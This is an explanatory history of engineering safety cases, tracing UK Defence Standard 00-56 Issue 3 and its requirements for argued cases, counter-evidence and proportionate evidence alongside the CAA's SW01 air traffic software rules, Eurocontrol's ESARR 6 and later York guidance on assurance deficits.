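# From Defence Standard 00-56 to civil, autonomous-systems and AI safety cases

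## What did the 2004 defence standard ask for?

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or runs a hazardous system writes one so that a regulator or customer can examine the reasoning before the system enters service and again when it changes. Engineers use the wider term "assurance case" for the same kind of document about any critical property, including safety.

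On 17 December 2004 the UK Ministry of Defence published Issue 3 of Defence Standard 00-56, the safety standard that it writes into contracts for military equipment and services. Earlier versions had concentrated on the procedures that a contractor should follow. Issue 3 required the contractor to make a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe. It also called for attention to evidence against that case, and for evidence in proportion to risk. Similar ideas appear in air traffic software rules, in standards for cars and driverless vehicles, in guidance on machine learning, and in proposals for safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). These similarities don't show who borrowed from whom, because some of the ideas were in print well before 2004 and engineers in different fields may have reached others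 on their own.

### Goals and prescriptions

*The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) uses a cliff edge to contrast the two main styles of safety rule. A goal-based rule requires that people be prevented from falling over the edge, while a prescriptive rule requires the landowner to install a rail one metre high. An inspector can check the rail with a tape measure. Under the goal-based rule, the landowner is free to build a wall or move the path inland, but has to show that the chosen measure works for children who climb as well as for adults who walk.

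Two of the four authors worked for Britain's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, and two for the safety consultancy Adelard. They traced British regulators' interest in goals to two public reports, Lord Robens's on health and safety at work (1972) and Lord Cullen's on the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster (1990). Both reports had criticised prescriptive regulation. A company that carries out every action on a mandatory list has met its legal duty, so if an accident still happens, the blame falls on whoever wrote the list, even though the company is legally responsible for safety. Lists are also based on past experience, so they suit innovative industries poorly and can even create new dangers there. They reflect best practice at the time they were written, and eventually they prevent companies from adopting anything better. Penny and colleagues added that narrow technical rules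 can obstruct open markets and raise costs.

They also noted that parts of Defence Standards 00-55 (on software) and 00-56 were already goal-based, and that after several years some contractors still struggled to formulate reasonable arguments or produce convincing evidence. Safety expertise was scarce. Many firms tried to add safety after the design was finished, and many bought components for which little evidence of integrity existed. This account was published three years before Issue 3, so the 2004 standard cannot have introduced goal-based rules to British defence, although it did extend them.

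It is still unclear whether goal-based standards produce safer systems than prescriptive ones. In *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, Rae and McDermid (2012) treated the two styles as products of different worldviews and asked whether there is any empirical basis for preferring one. They reached no definitive conclusion, but they identified benefits of the goal-based style and suggested how one might look for evidence.

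### From Issue 2 to Issue 3

The Ministry of Defence had published the first version of 00-56, an interim standard, on 5 April 1991. According to the engineering paper *Safety Management*, developers using it had to record how critical a system was to safety and, where relevant, how they had managed safety over its life. Such records provide evidence, but keeping them does not require developers to explain why the evidence is enough.

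Issue 2 followed on 13 December 1996. Its mandatory part, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems Part 1* (1996), prescribed the management procedures, analysis techniques and verification activities for each phase of a project, but left rules for the design itself to other documents. Contractors had to adapt their safety planning to the particular system. Where established design standards for the sector dealt with every hazard in the preliminary analysis, contractors could apply those standards rigorously instead of doing further analysis, provided that the independent safety auditor and the Ministry's project manager agreed.

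According to McDermid's *Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards*, pressure for revision came from industry's experience with the standards and from an internal Ministry programme, the "Standards Breakthrough process". *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (Hamilton, 2005) described the result as a move away from mandating specific processes. Suppliers would instead justify their systems through safety cases with explicit arguments and compelling evidence. Hamilton saw flexibility as the main gain, especially for systems that use commercial off-the-shelf components. A contractor who buys a finished operating system cannot make its developers go back and follow a military procedure, but may still be able to gather evidence about how the product behaves. Hamilton also expected trouble, since both suppliers and procurers would need new skills.

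The mandatory part shrank from 43 pages to 22, accompanied by 82 pages of optional guidance. Issue 3 also replaced several related standards, including 00-55, which the Ministry declared obsolete on 29 April 2005. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) records that people then expected 00-56 to provide the guidance on safety-related software. Software therefore had to meet the same general requirement for argument and evidence as the rest of a weapon or ship.

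Issue 3 was an interim standard. On 1 June 2007 the Ministry replaced it with Issue 4, removed the interim tag, and described the changes as an update "for clarity". For the detailed clauses, this section uses the mandatory part of Issue 4, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), in place of the 2004 text. The substitution is reasonable but inexact. The scope clause in the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems Part 1* (2004) required contractors to match their safety effort to the potential risk and the complexity of the system. In 2007 the Ministry added a third factor, the unfamiliarity of the circumstances. This changed the substance of the requirement, so wording from the 2007 text is only probable evidence of what the 2004 text said.

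### The argued safety case

Clause 9.1 of the 2007 text required the contractor to produce a safety case on behalf of the "Duty Holder", the person in the Ministry with specific responsibility for managing the system's safety. The document had to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system was safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case could meet some of these criteria and fail others. For example, a contractor might deliver ten thousand pages of sound test results that no reviewer can follow, or a clear argument with a false step in it. Because the case had to address a given application and environment, the contractor could not simply claim that a product was safe. A case for using a truck on European roads, for instance, would not be enough to show that it was safe in a desert.

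Clause 9.5 required the safety case to include an argument showing that the evidence was sufficient. A contractor who had run every test in the plan still had to explain why those tests and their results supported the safety case's conclusion.

The Ministry of Defence considered a system safe when the contractor had shown that its risks were "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and either broadly acceptable or at least tolerable. A risk is ALARP when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and the Ministry counted lost defence capability as a cost. Although the standard was goal-based, the system also had to meet any relevant prescriptive safety requirements.

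Engineers commonly divide a safety case into claim, argument and evidence. The claim is the statement to be established, the evidence is the facts that support it, and the argument connects the two. For example, the claim might be that a crane's brake will hold a full load after a power cut, and the evidence might be fifty tests in which it did. The argument would explain why those tests represent the loads, temperatures and wear that the brake will meet in service. Most disputes over a safety case concern the argument. Adelard had set out this structure in a safety case manual in 1998, as Penny and colleagues noted, so defence contractors could have learned it before the 2004 standard.

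The structure resembles the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's general model of argument, which *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) explains for safety engineers. In Toulmin's model, a "warrant" links data to a claim, and "backing" shows that the warrant holds. The model also includes qualifiers, which express how probable the claim is, and rebuttals, which describe circumstances in which it might fail. A plain division into claim, argument and evidence has no separate category for rebuttals, so a writer who wants them has to add them deliberately.

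Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses boxes and arrows to show a safety case's claims, the strategies for breaking them down, the context and the evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) lists GSN and Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) as the common choices of notation.

The contractor had to keep the safety case up to date through the life of the contract while looking ahead to the full life of the system, and to issue summary reports as the contract required. It also had to appoint a project safety manager, set up a safety committee, keep a log of hazards and arrange audits. The standard even fixed the order of remedies: eliminate the hazard if possible, then reduce the risk by engineering, and only then rely on people's behaviour. The Ministry of Defence's guidance, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems Part 2* (2004), observed that most clauses left the means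 of compliance open. That is a fair description of how a contractor might demonstrate safety, but the contractor had much less freedom in how to manage it.

### Evidence against the case

People who write an argument for a conclusion tend to collect support for it. The 2007 text partly addressed this in its rules on feedback. Clause 13.6 required the contractor to record and analyse data from the system's use so as to validate the safety case and strengthen it where appropriate. If data might refute the argument or the evidence, the contractor had to find out the true situation. If the refutation held up, the contractor had to take remedial action and then revise the case. Clause 13.5 also required the contractor to look at accidents and near misses with similar systems within its own or the Ministry's experience, and clause 13.8 required it to tell the Duty Holder about safety issues at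 the earliest practicable opportunity.

These requirements all concern data that arrive once a system is in use. They do not oblige anyone to challenge the argument before then, and the word "counter-evidence" does not appear in the mandatory part of Issue 4.

*An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, quotes a passage from Issue 4, the 2007 standard, which said that people should challenge the evidence and arguments "in an attempt to refute them" throughout the life of the system. The passage defined counter-evidence as newly discovered evidence that could undermine an argument already accepted. It is missing from Part 1, so it almost certainly comes from Part 2, the optional guidance. The wording also suggests this, because the passage uses "should", while the Ministry marked mandatory requirements with "shall" or "must".

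The quotation supports dating the term to 2007 and treating it as guidance rather than a contractual duty. The Ministry may have carried the passage over from the 2004 guidance, which had the same number of pages, or added it in 2007, when it also added unfamiliarity to the scope clause. There is no firm evidence for either possibility, so the passage cannot be confidently credited to the 2004 standard.

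The same idea also appeared outside the Ministry. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid listed new safety evidence, along with changes in design and regulation, among the things that can challenge a safety case during a system's life. They added that many standards increasingly recognised the need to deal with such challenges. Kelly and McDermid later joined Menon and Hawkins in explaining the "Standard of Best Practice" of August 2009, which the Ministry had commissioned to help people apply Issue 4 to software. The demand there was stricter, in that managers deciding whether to accept a safety argument should see evidence that someone had searched for counter-evidence, and an assessment of how any relevant findings affected the argument.

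The three demands differ in strength: a contractual duty to respond to adverse data from use, optional guidance to try to refute the safety case, and best-practice advice to document a search before acceptance. A later standard that includes one of them does not necessarily include the others.

Clause 11.3.2 required the contractor to provide diverse evidence, so that an error or uncertainty in one item would not undermine the whole argument, and to agree the strategy for doing so with the Duty Holder. For example, a test campaign and a mathematical analysis are less likely to share a mistake than two test campaigns on the same faulty rig. Diverse evidence does not replace a search for contrary facts, because a contractor can assemble many independent items that are all favourable.

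### Evidence in proportion to risk

In its 2004 guidance, the Ministry of Defence called proportionality "fundamental" to the standard. Simple systems might need few safety requirements and a simpler safety case, while complex systems and demanding operations would need more effort. Clause 11.3.1 of the 2007 text applied this principle to evidence, whose quantity and quality had to be commensurate with the system's potential risk, its complexity and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances.

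In an invented example, a shipyard fits a naval vessel with two new systems. One is a deck winch controller of a type that crews have used for decades. It runs the motor, applies a brake and cuts the power at an overload limit. The other system loads missiles from a magazine into launchers, a job that sailors used to do by hand. Its software plans each movement from camera images.

The winch could drop a load and kill someone on deck, so it needs a safety case, but the case can be short. It might rest on a list of hazards, load tests of the brake, proof that the equipment meets the usual lifting rules, and the service record of the same model on other ships. The tests and the service record are reasonably diverse, because a fault in the test rig would not affect the service record.

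For the missile loader, the worst accident is an explosion in the magazine and the loss of the ship. The contractor cannot justify thin evidence by arguing that safeguards make this accident very unlikely, because in 2004 the Ministry of Defence defined potential risk as the risk without mitigation. The safeguards also need evidence, and under clause 11.3.1.1 of the later text, the amount needed for each one depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose an independent electrical interlock, which stops the arm when a missile leaves its path, provides nearly all of the reduction, and a warning light provides very little. The interlock then needs most of the work: analysis of its possible faults, tests in which engineers break it on purpose, and review by people outside the design team. The camera software needs trials with dummy missiles in poor light and heavy seas, simulation of conditions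 too dangerous to stage, and analysis of the code.

Novelty adds a further demand. In the guidance of 2007 the Ministry of Defence said that the depth of a safety case should follow uncertainty as well as risk, and sorted systems by whether the problem and the solution were familiar:

| Problem | Solution | What the safety case should concentrate on | The Ministry's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | No great depth of analysis | A ship stability certificate |
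| Unfamiliar | Familiar | Analysis of the problem | Commercial equipment from another domain |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Why the novel solution is acceptable in its context of use | Automation of a manual task |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Much more detailed analysis and argument, with deeper evidence | None |

The missile loader automates a manual task, so its contractor must justify the automation specifically. The winch could also change category if the shipyard buys its controller from a maker of quarry machinery. The device would be no more complex and a falling load no more deadly, but nobody would know how the controller would cope with salt water and a rolling deck. The 2007 text gave a separate reason to ask for more evidence in that situation, which the 2004 scope clause did not. The difference may have been smaller in practice, since a careful engineer would already have treated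 ignorance of the setting as part of the risk.

"Commensurate" meant more rigour for more risk, but the mandatory part had no table in which a contractor could look up how many tests to run. Many safety standards fill this gap with integrity levels, grades that set how rigorously engineers must develop a safety function. The Ministry's 2007 guidance, in a passage that Menon and colleagues quoted, gave a safety integrity requirement as one example of how to vary rigour with risk. Under the guidance of both years, the final test was whether the safety case was accepted, and the Ministry advised contractors to keep talking to the Duty Holder and any regulator throughout the project. If the contractor and the Duty Holder could not agree to accept a risk, they were to negotiate with an independent arbiter acceptable to both. The rigour required therefore depended heavily on the judgement of the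 people representing the Ministry.

### Four tests of descent

Deciding whether a later rule descends from this standard takes several kinds of evidence, since no single kind is conclusive.

Penny and colleagues wrote in 2001 that a regulator needs evidence "commensurate with the software risks". This is very close to the Ministry's wording, but a 2001 paper cannot have copied it from a 2004 standard. An earlier issue of 00-56 might still have influenced the paper, so the comparison has to name the issue. Even when a text is later than the standard, the dates alone do little to prove that it borrowed from it.

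Citations are the most direct sign of borrowing, but a writer may cite a standard only for its definition of a safety case, or to reject it. A missing citation is weaker evidence that nothing was borrowed, because standards committees often don't name their sources.

Shared wording is stronger evidence of a common source when the words are unusual. "Argument" and "evidence" are too common to suggest much, but the phrase "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" is distinctive enough to suggest a common text. A later author may still have found it in an intermediate document.

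Shared authors or institutions show how an idea could have travelled between documents. John McDermid of the University of York wrote about the reworking of 00-56, about safety case maintenance and, with Menon, about software under Issue 4. A career like this makes both borrowing and a common source plausible, since one person can carry the same idea into two standards without either standard being the source of the other. The paper by Menon and colleagues passes all four tests, as it came after Issue 4, cites it, quotes its definition and acknowledges the Ministry's funding. Where a later document passes only one or two, a common source and independent arrival both remain possible.

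## Did UK air traffic software rules follow the defence standard or precede it?

The UK's air traffic software rules preceded Issue 3 of Defence Standard 00-56 but drew substantially on earlier defence standards. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) published its goal-based rules, known as SW01, in December 2002, and the Ministry of Defence published Issue 3 in 2004. Consultants who had helped the CAA with SW01 later worked on the software part of Issue 3.

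### What was in print before 2002

Many of the ideas came from the nuclear industry. In *Safety and Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Bishop (2010) traced the work of their firm, Adelard, to the time of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, when they worked on the case for the reactor's computer protection system. In 1988 a committee of British government departments and agencies set up a working group on safety-related software, with members from the CAA and the Ministry of Defence. The Health and Safety Executive led the effort, which in 1990 produced a consultation document called SafeIT and a framework for standards. Penny and colleagues later described that framework as the first published implementation of the strategy behind SW01. Civil and military officials therefore shared a source long before the CAA wrote its rules.

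Defence was the first to make the idea an explicit requirement for software. In 1989 the Ministry of Defence issued a draft of 00-55 that centred on mathematical proof and statistical testing. Some people tried to avoid it by classifying their systems as not safety-critical, which was part of the reason for writing the broader 00-56. According to Bloomfield and Bishop, whose firm Adelard drafted the safety case requirements, the revised 00-55 of 1997 was the first standard to explicitly require a software safety case. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) quotes its requirement that the contractor present a "well-organised and reasoned justification based on objective evidence" that the software met the safety aspects of its requirements.

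| Date | Document | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | SafeIT standards framework | An early goal-based strategy for software |
| August 1997 | Defence Standard 00-55, Issue 2 | An explicit requirement for a software safety case |
| 1998 | Adelard's safety case manual | A structure of claims, arguments and evidence |
| 1998 or 1999 (citations differ) | Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis at York | A full description of Goal Structuring Notation |
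| November 1999 | Ministry of Defence policy on off-the-shelf software | A goal-based policy, still without detailed guidance |
| 2001 | Penny and colleagues' account of SW01 | A public description of the draft |
| December 2002 | SW01, in the CAA's publication CAP 670 | Goal-based rules for air traffic software |
| November 2003 | ESARR 6, from Eurocontrol | Similar goals for air traffic software across Europe |
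| December 2004 | Defence Standard 00-56, Issue 3 | A goal-based safety case for all defence systems |

The CAA began drafting SW01 in 1998 and was working on it while several of these documents were coming out. York Software Ltd helped with the first version, and Adelard and CSE International helped with later ones.

### What the CAA required

CAP 670, the CAA's *Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2003), covers software in its chapter SW01, which applies when a ground system, such as a radar processor or a radio link, needs software to meet a safety requirement. The chapter's prime objective is to reduce the risks of deploying that software to a tolerable level. The 2001 draft also required the risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. The CAA left those words out of the published objective, whereas the Ministry of Defence made them part of its definition of a safe system.

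A provider could not meet the objective simply by having safe software. It also needed arguments and evidence to show that the risks were tolerable, and it had to demonstrate five things:

- The software safety requirements state correctly what is necessary and sufficient for tolerable safety in the system concerned (requirements validity).
- The software meets those requirements (requirements satisfaction).
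- Engineers can trace each requirement to the level of design at which they show that the software meets it (requirements traceability).
- Other functions in the software do not interfere with the ones that serve safety (non-interference).
- The arguments and evidence all come from a known version of the software and the data and documents used to produce it (configuration consistency).

The 2001 draft had four assurance objectives and treated non-interference as part of traceability. Penny and colleagues explained that non-interference mattered because functions are easy to add to software but hard to keep independent of each other. A program can implement every safety requirement correctly and still fail because an unrelated function has used up the memory.

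Validity requires work throughout a project, because design decisions can create hazards that nobody foresaw at the start. For example, project managers rarely choose an operating system at the level of the whole air traffic system, yet the choice limits what anyone can later claim about safety. Under the draft, developers had to analyse the hazards of such decisions and record a defence against each one. If the defence was in software, it became a new safety requirement.

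Each requirement also had to describe a complete piece of behaviour. The CAA listed seven attributes: functional properties, timing, robustness, reliability, accuracy, use of resources and tolerance of overload. A developer who left one out had to argue that it did not apply. Having all the attributes in one place made it easier for a reviewer to check that the requirement was complete and to decide how much evidence it needed.

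Only the objectives were mandatory. The CAA labelled everything after them as guidance, and a provider could propose a different method, subject to the CAA's agreement.

### Direct evidence, backing evidence and the five levels

Direct evidence bears on the claim itself, such as a tester's measurement of how long a computer takes to respond. Backing evidence gives reasons to trust the direct evidence, for example that the clock was accurate and the tester was independent of the designers. Both kinds can come from testing, experience in service or analysis. Penny and colleagues counted reviews, inspections and simulations as analysis, as well as mathematical work.

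The amount of evidence needed depends on the Assurance Evidence Level (AEL), which runs from 1 to 5. The service provider proposes a level for each software safety requirement, and the regulator decides whether to accept it. The level rises mainly with the harm a failure could contribute to. Under the 2003 guidance, for example, a developer was expected to identify hazardous failure modes in the software requirements at every level, in the internal design from AEL 2 upwards, and in the source code only at AELs 4 and 5.

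An AEL and an integrity level are both grades based on risk, but an integrity level helps a developer choose suitable practices for building a function, while an AEL sets the evidence the regulator needs before approving it. The CAA needed its own scale because suppliers in an open market could use any recognised standard, and each standard came from a different industry with its own grades. One supplier might follow the aviation guideline DO-178B and another the general electronics standard IEC 61508. The AEL gave the CAA a single measure for both. It also meant that a supplier could follow every practice for its integrity level and still lack enough evidence about how the finished product behaved.

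The CAA's staff wanted the level to reflect more than the severity of an accident. Penny and colleagues thought, for example, that a project under stress, with a complex requirement, inexperienced contractors and a long chain of subcontracts, deserved closer oversight than a small system from one experienced firm that had built something similar. They tried scoring methods and decision graphs but found no procedure suitable for a regulation. The Ministry of Defence's demand for evidence in proportion to risk, complexity and unfamiliarity addresses much the same problem, and also leaves people to judge how much weight each factor should have.

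At the higher levels the CAA expected a "secondary argument", independent of the main one and with its own direct and backing evidence. Penny and colleagues gave two reasons: a single source of evidence may not be enough to establish the claim, and it is easier to overlook something in a long, rigorous argument.

### A radar display, worked through

The CAA's *Guidance for Producing SW 01 Safety Arguments for COTS Equipment* (2010) (COTS means commercial off-the-shelf) warned against requirements that simply ask for a low probability of "corruption of radar data", a wording that had been common in the past. In a system that processes radar signals and shows aircraft positions to controllers, corruption could mean a wrong position, a wrong call sign or a late update, and each would have different effects and need different tests. The CAA's sample requirement instead specified that the probability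 of the processor delaying position updates by more than two seconds must not exceed 4 × 10⁻³ per hour, or about one delay in 250 hours. The CAA offered this figure only as an illustration.

The claim to support is that the software meets this requirement. The CAA's *Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2019) contains detailed guidance on timing, which would lead to evidence of roughly this kind:

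| Source | Direct evidence | Backing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measured delays with little or no traffic, normal traffic and the maximum planned traffic | Reasons to think that these loads match real operation; testers independent of the designers; checks on the test tools |
| Analysis | A calculation of the longest time that the software can take to respond | Reasons to think that the calculation fits the actual processor and its input and output devices; qualified analysts |

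At AELs 1 and 2 the provider may rely on testing alone. From AEL 3 upwards the main argument must come from analysis, with testing as the secondary one. This makes sense for timing, because tests may miss a delay caused by a rare combination of events, while a sound worst-case calculation includes it. At AEL 4 the CAA expects rigorous arguments that the timing is correct, and at AEL 5 it expects proof. At AELs 1 to 3 the test rig may differ from the operational system if someone assesses the differences, but at AELs 4 and 5 the two must have identical configurations.

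These results cover only one of the five objectives. The airport must also explain why two seconds is the right limit for its traffic, and trace that limit to the part of the design it tested. It must show that less important functions, such as logging, cannot delay the display, and that the tested version is the one it will install. If the supplier changes the software after the tests, the measurements may still be accurate, but only for the earlier version.

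### Where testing runs out

The sample requirement also includes a rate, and testing can establish a rate only within limits. In 2019 the CAA asked for at least 95% statistical confidence when a provider uses tests or service experience to support a reliability claim. The cost of that is easy to work out if the software fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing no failures in T hours is then

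P(no failures) = e^(−λT).

The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which a failure-free run of length T would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20 ≈ 2.996, so the bound is about 3/T.

For the radar display, 3/T must be no more than 4 × 10⁻³, so 750 hours, or about a month, without a late update would be enough. Demonstrating a mean time between failures of 100,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years on one machine. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours.

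A hundred machines running in parallel could complete 300,000 hours in about four months, but only if each one faced realistic and varied traffic. If they all replayed the same recording, they would mostly repeat one test. The formula also holds only if the rate stays constant, the inputs resemble those in service and someone notices every failure. Doubt about these assumptions makes the true limit tighter than the arithmetic suggests, and Bloomfield and Bishop observed that early work on the limits of testing, from around 1993, had not included that doubt.

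Penny and colleagues put the practical limit of convincing testing at about 10⁵ hours between failures. The CAA restricted its off-the-shelf guidance to equipment that needed a failure rate no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour, because it did not consider the evidence credible beyond that point. Service experience can supply more hours; fifty installations would accumulate 300,000 in about eight months. The provider would have to show that the software, hardware and setting were sufficiently similar, and that the operators had recorded failures reliably. For reliability at AEL 5, the 2019 guidance calls for analysis, service experience and testing together.

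### Why providers found it difficult

When they wrote the draft, Penny and colleagues already knew how much trouble defence contractors had with goal-based standards, and did not think rules alone would fix it. They recommended that companies share acceptable safety arguments, perhaps through industry clubs, and reuse justifications for common components such as databases. They also wanted templates, software tools for drawing and reviewing arguments, and worked examples, though commercial secrecy would make real ones hard to find. They expected that changing the culture would require commitment from management and perhaps take several years.

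For large organisations with approved safety procedures, the CAA audited samples of work instead of approving each safety case, so an experienced firm could keep writing cases in its old style. To address this, Penny and colleagues suggested that auditors could turn SW01's goals into questions to ask during their visits.

Kelly found a similar weakness when reviewing safety cases in several industries. Many contained hundreds of pages of fault analysis but little explanation of how it supported the safety objectives, so readers had to guess the argument. York addressed this with Goal Structuring Notation, which engineers were by then using for fighter aircraft, railway signalling, British military air traffic systems and Swedish air traffic control. The notation can expose a missing step in an argument, but engineers still have to supply it. In 2010, Bloomfield and Bishop still found that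 practitioners seldom made their arguments explicit.

The CAA had the same problem after it published SW01. In its guidance on off-the-shelf equipment, first published in 2008, the CAA reported that all parties agreed the principles were sound, but air traffic providers were unclear how to meet the objectives. It therefore supplied complete argument templates, which providers could adapt slightly and fill with references to their own evidence. It also awarded points for different types of evidence. For equipment with a required failure rate no lower than 10⁻⁴ per hour, a provider needed 100 points each for integrity and correct function.

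This brought back some of what goal-based regulation was supposed to remove, because the CAA allowed only the listed types of evidence under the scheme and a provider could aim for 100 points without thinking much about the product. But the scheme was optional, and the CAA encouraged providers to develop better arguments than the templates. A template was probably more useful than complete freedom to a small airport that wanted to install a modem.

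### Who borrowed from whom

Published sources show that SW01 drew on defence work. Penny and colleagues cited the Ministry of Defence's 1999 off-the-shelf policy and discussed 00-55 and 00-56 as existing examples of goal-based standards. In its 2003 text, the CAA named 00-56 as one of several descriptions of the system safety analysis that should come before SW01, and 00-55 as a possible way to produce the evidence. The current version of 00-56 was then Issue 2, which prescribed procedures, so the CAA was citing it for hazard analysis and not for the argued safety case.

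The 1997 version of 00-55 is a more likely model for SW01's arguments. Bloomfield and Bishop listed its main features, including attention to attributes other than correctness, arguments with several independent "legs", and a sound process to make the evidence trustworthy. These correspond closely to SW01's seven attributes, secondary arguments and backing evidence. Adelard worked on both documents, so the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the firm also drew on nuclear safety cases with several legs, so both documents may have taken that feature from there, rather than one from the other.

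Even those involved described the method's origins differently at different times. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, called Toulmin's work the basis of Adelard's method, but six years later Bloomfield and Bishop wrote that the method resembled Toulmin's but had developed "somewhat independently". The term "backing" in SW01 sounds like Toulmin's, but he used it for what supports a rule of inference, while the CAA used it for what supports a piece of evidence.

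Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra also provide the best evidence of influence in the other direction, from SW01 to 00-56. In 2004, they cited SW01 as a standard that contained some of their ideas, and said they had taken those ideas further in the software part of "the new version" of 00-56. Their reference list gives the 1996 issue, but that was already eight years old, so they almost certainly meant the forthcoming Issue 3. They also criticised SW01 for mixing claims about the system with claims about the quality of the evidence, such as configuration consistency, and proposed a separate structure for each.

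This shows that the same people carried the approach from one set of rules to the other, but not that the Ministry took any clause from the CAA. McDermid's 2003 paper on the plans for 00-56 cited American military standards, IEC 61508 and three civil aviation documents, but not SW01. It also cited a 2001 survey of the defence standards and notes from a workshop in November of that year. The Ministry's review was therefore under way before the CAA published SW01, though after the draft of SW01 became public, and the two revisions overlapped.

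The wording of the safety case definition shows its origin more clearly. Adelard's 1998 manual, as Bloomfield and Bishop quoted it, defined a safety case as documentary evidence that made a "convincing and valid argument" that a system was adequately "safe for a given application in a given environment". The revised 00-56 keeps "valid" and ends with the same nine words, but it begins with "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which shifts the emphasis from the evidence to the argument. The Ministry's definition probably came from the manual, directly or through Adelard's staff, so SW01 need not have been a link.

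The two regulators diverged on grades. Bloomfield and Bishop noted that software integrity levels disappeared when the Ministry merged 00-55 into 00-56 in 2004. The CAA kept its five AELs and its tables of acceptable evidence. Issue 3 of 00-56 was therefore more thoroughly goal-based than the CAA's rules, although it came later.

There is less sign that Issue 3 influenced later versions of SW01. *CAP670 / SW01*, a page by the programming-tool maker AdaCore, quotes a passage from an unspecified edition in which the two defence standards appear together as "Def Stan 00-55/56". The joint name would fit a date after the standards merged, but the passage uses them as the 2003 text did, for hazard analysis and as a source of evidence.

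The CAA's advice covered the idea of counter-evidence in 2003, before Issue 3 existed. If tests, analysis or service experience failed to show that the software met its assurance requirements, the provider was to treat this as evidence that the software was not safe to enter service, unless it could argue for an exception, for instance because another part of the system would contain the failure. The CAA's *Guidance on Reasoning that SW 01 does not apply to a Change* (2009) uses the term itself in its conditions for claiming that a hardware replacement affects no software, one of which is that testing has produced "no counter evidence" of effects on other components. The Ministry had defined counter-evidence two years earlier, but the phrase is ordinary enough that the CAA may have arrived at it independently.

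By 2019 the CAA expected providers who relied on service experience to make every field report of a relevant failure available. It also expected testers to analyse the faults they found and any undiscovered faults these implied. Such rules make it harder to hide bad results but, unlike the Ministry's guidance, they do not call for anyone to try to refute the safety argument.

### Through Europe and back to Britain

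Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental organisation for air traffic safety in Europe, adopted its own software requirement, *ESARR 6 Software in ATM Systems*, in November 2003. Its prime objective is almost the same as the CAA's, and its general requirements cover the same five subjects. Eurocontrol required assurances to come from a known executable version, "a known range of configuration data" and a known set of software products and descriptions. The SW01 draft of 2001 had the same three items in the same order, with "adaptation data" in place of "configuration data". The CAA's published text reduced them to two. Eurocontrol's drafting group started work in November 2000, so it probably used the SW01 draft or shared a source with it.

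The European version put more weight on management. A provider had to set up a "software safety assurance system" with at least four assurance levels, and decide which assurances each level needed and which of those needed independent checking. Rigour had to increase with the criticality of the software, so this rule also required proportionate evidence a year before Issue 3. Level 1 was for the most critical software, the reverse of the CAA's scale. Providers also had to use operational experience to check that they had assigned the levels sensibly.

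The requirement took effect in November 2006. The European Commission then made it EU law in *Commission Regulation (EC) No 482/2008* (2008), which applied to new software from January 2009 and to changes in existing software from July 2010. Two sets of rules with slightly different wording now covered the same systems. To remove the duplication, Eurocontrol replaced its own text with the Commission's in *ESARR 6 Software in ATM Functional Systems* (2010) and stated that the obligations had not changed.

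In March 2017 the Commission adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which sets common requirements for providers of air traffic management and air navigation services. It repealed the 2008 regulation when it began to apply on 2 January 2020. SW01 was still in CAP 670 when the CAA amended that document in June 2019, with effect from August.

There is less evidence about the position in 2026. The CAA's website lists its guidance on off-the-shelf equipment, *AMC to CAP 670 SW 01* (2010), as "Current" and describes it as an acceptable means of compliance with SW01. The only date on the listing is the guidance's own, March 2010, and the listing does not show how many providers use it. If the status is up to date, an airport buying a network switch can still use argument templates that the CAA based on industrial practice in 2005.

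## How did the defence standard develop after 2004?

When the Ministry of Defence retired 00-55 and dropped software integrity levels, contractors still had to argue that their software evidence was sufficient, but they had no scale to measure it against. A supplier whose software had passed 3,000 tests could not tell from the standard whether to run 3,000 more, commission a mathematical analysis or stop. Menon and colleagues report that the Ministry's project team for the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter had difficulty determining whether the engine control and cockpit display software was safe, and they attribute this to a lack of clear guidance. The Ministry looked for guidance first at the University of York and later in civil standards.

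### Judging what is missing

The Software Systems Engineering Initiative at York completed its interim Standard of Best Practice in August 2009. The guidance centres on "assurance", meaning justifiable confidence that a claim is true, and the "assurance deficit", an uncertainty or lack of information that weakens this confidence. Every software safety case has deficits, because nobody can know everything relevant about a program, the system around it and its operating environment. The York group therefore asked contractors to find the deficits and either reduce each one or justify leaving it, instead of requiring a set quantity of evidence.

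Deficits arise as engineers build the argument, because each choice of claim, assumption or evidence leaves something out. To judge a deficit, engineers first ask how much the safety case depends on the affected claim, and then how much the missing information could change their confidence in that claim. Suppose software on a ship's winch cuts the motor when the load is too heavy, but nobody has tested it below freezing. The gap is serious if the software is the only protection and the load sensor may drift in the cold. A similar gap in testing a display that counts motor hours would hardly matter.

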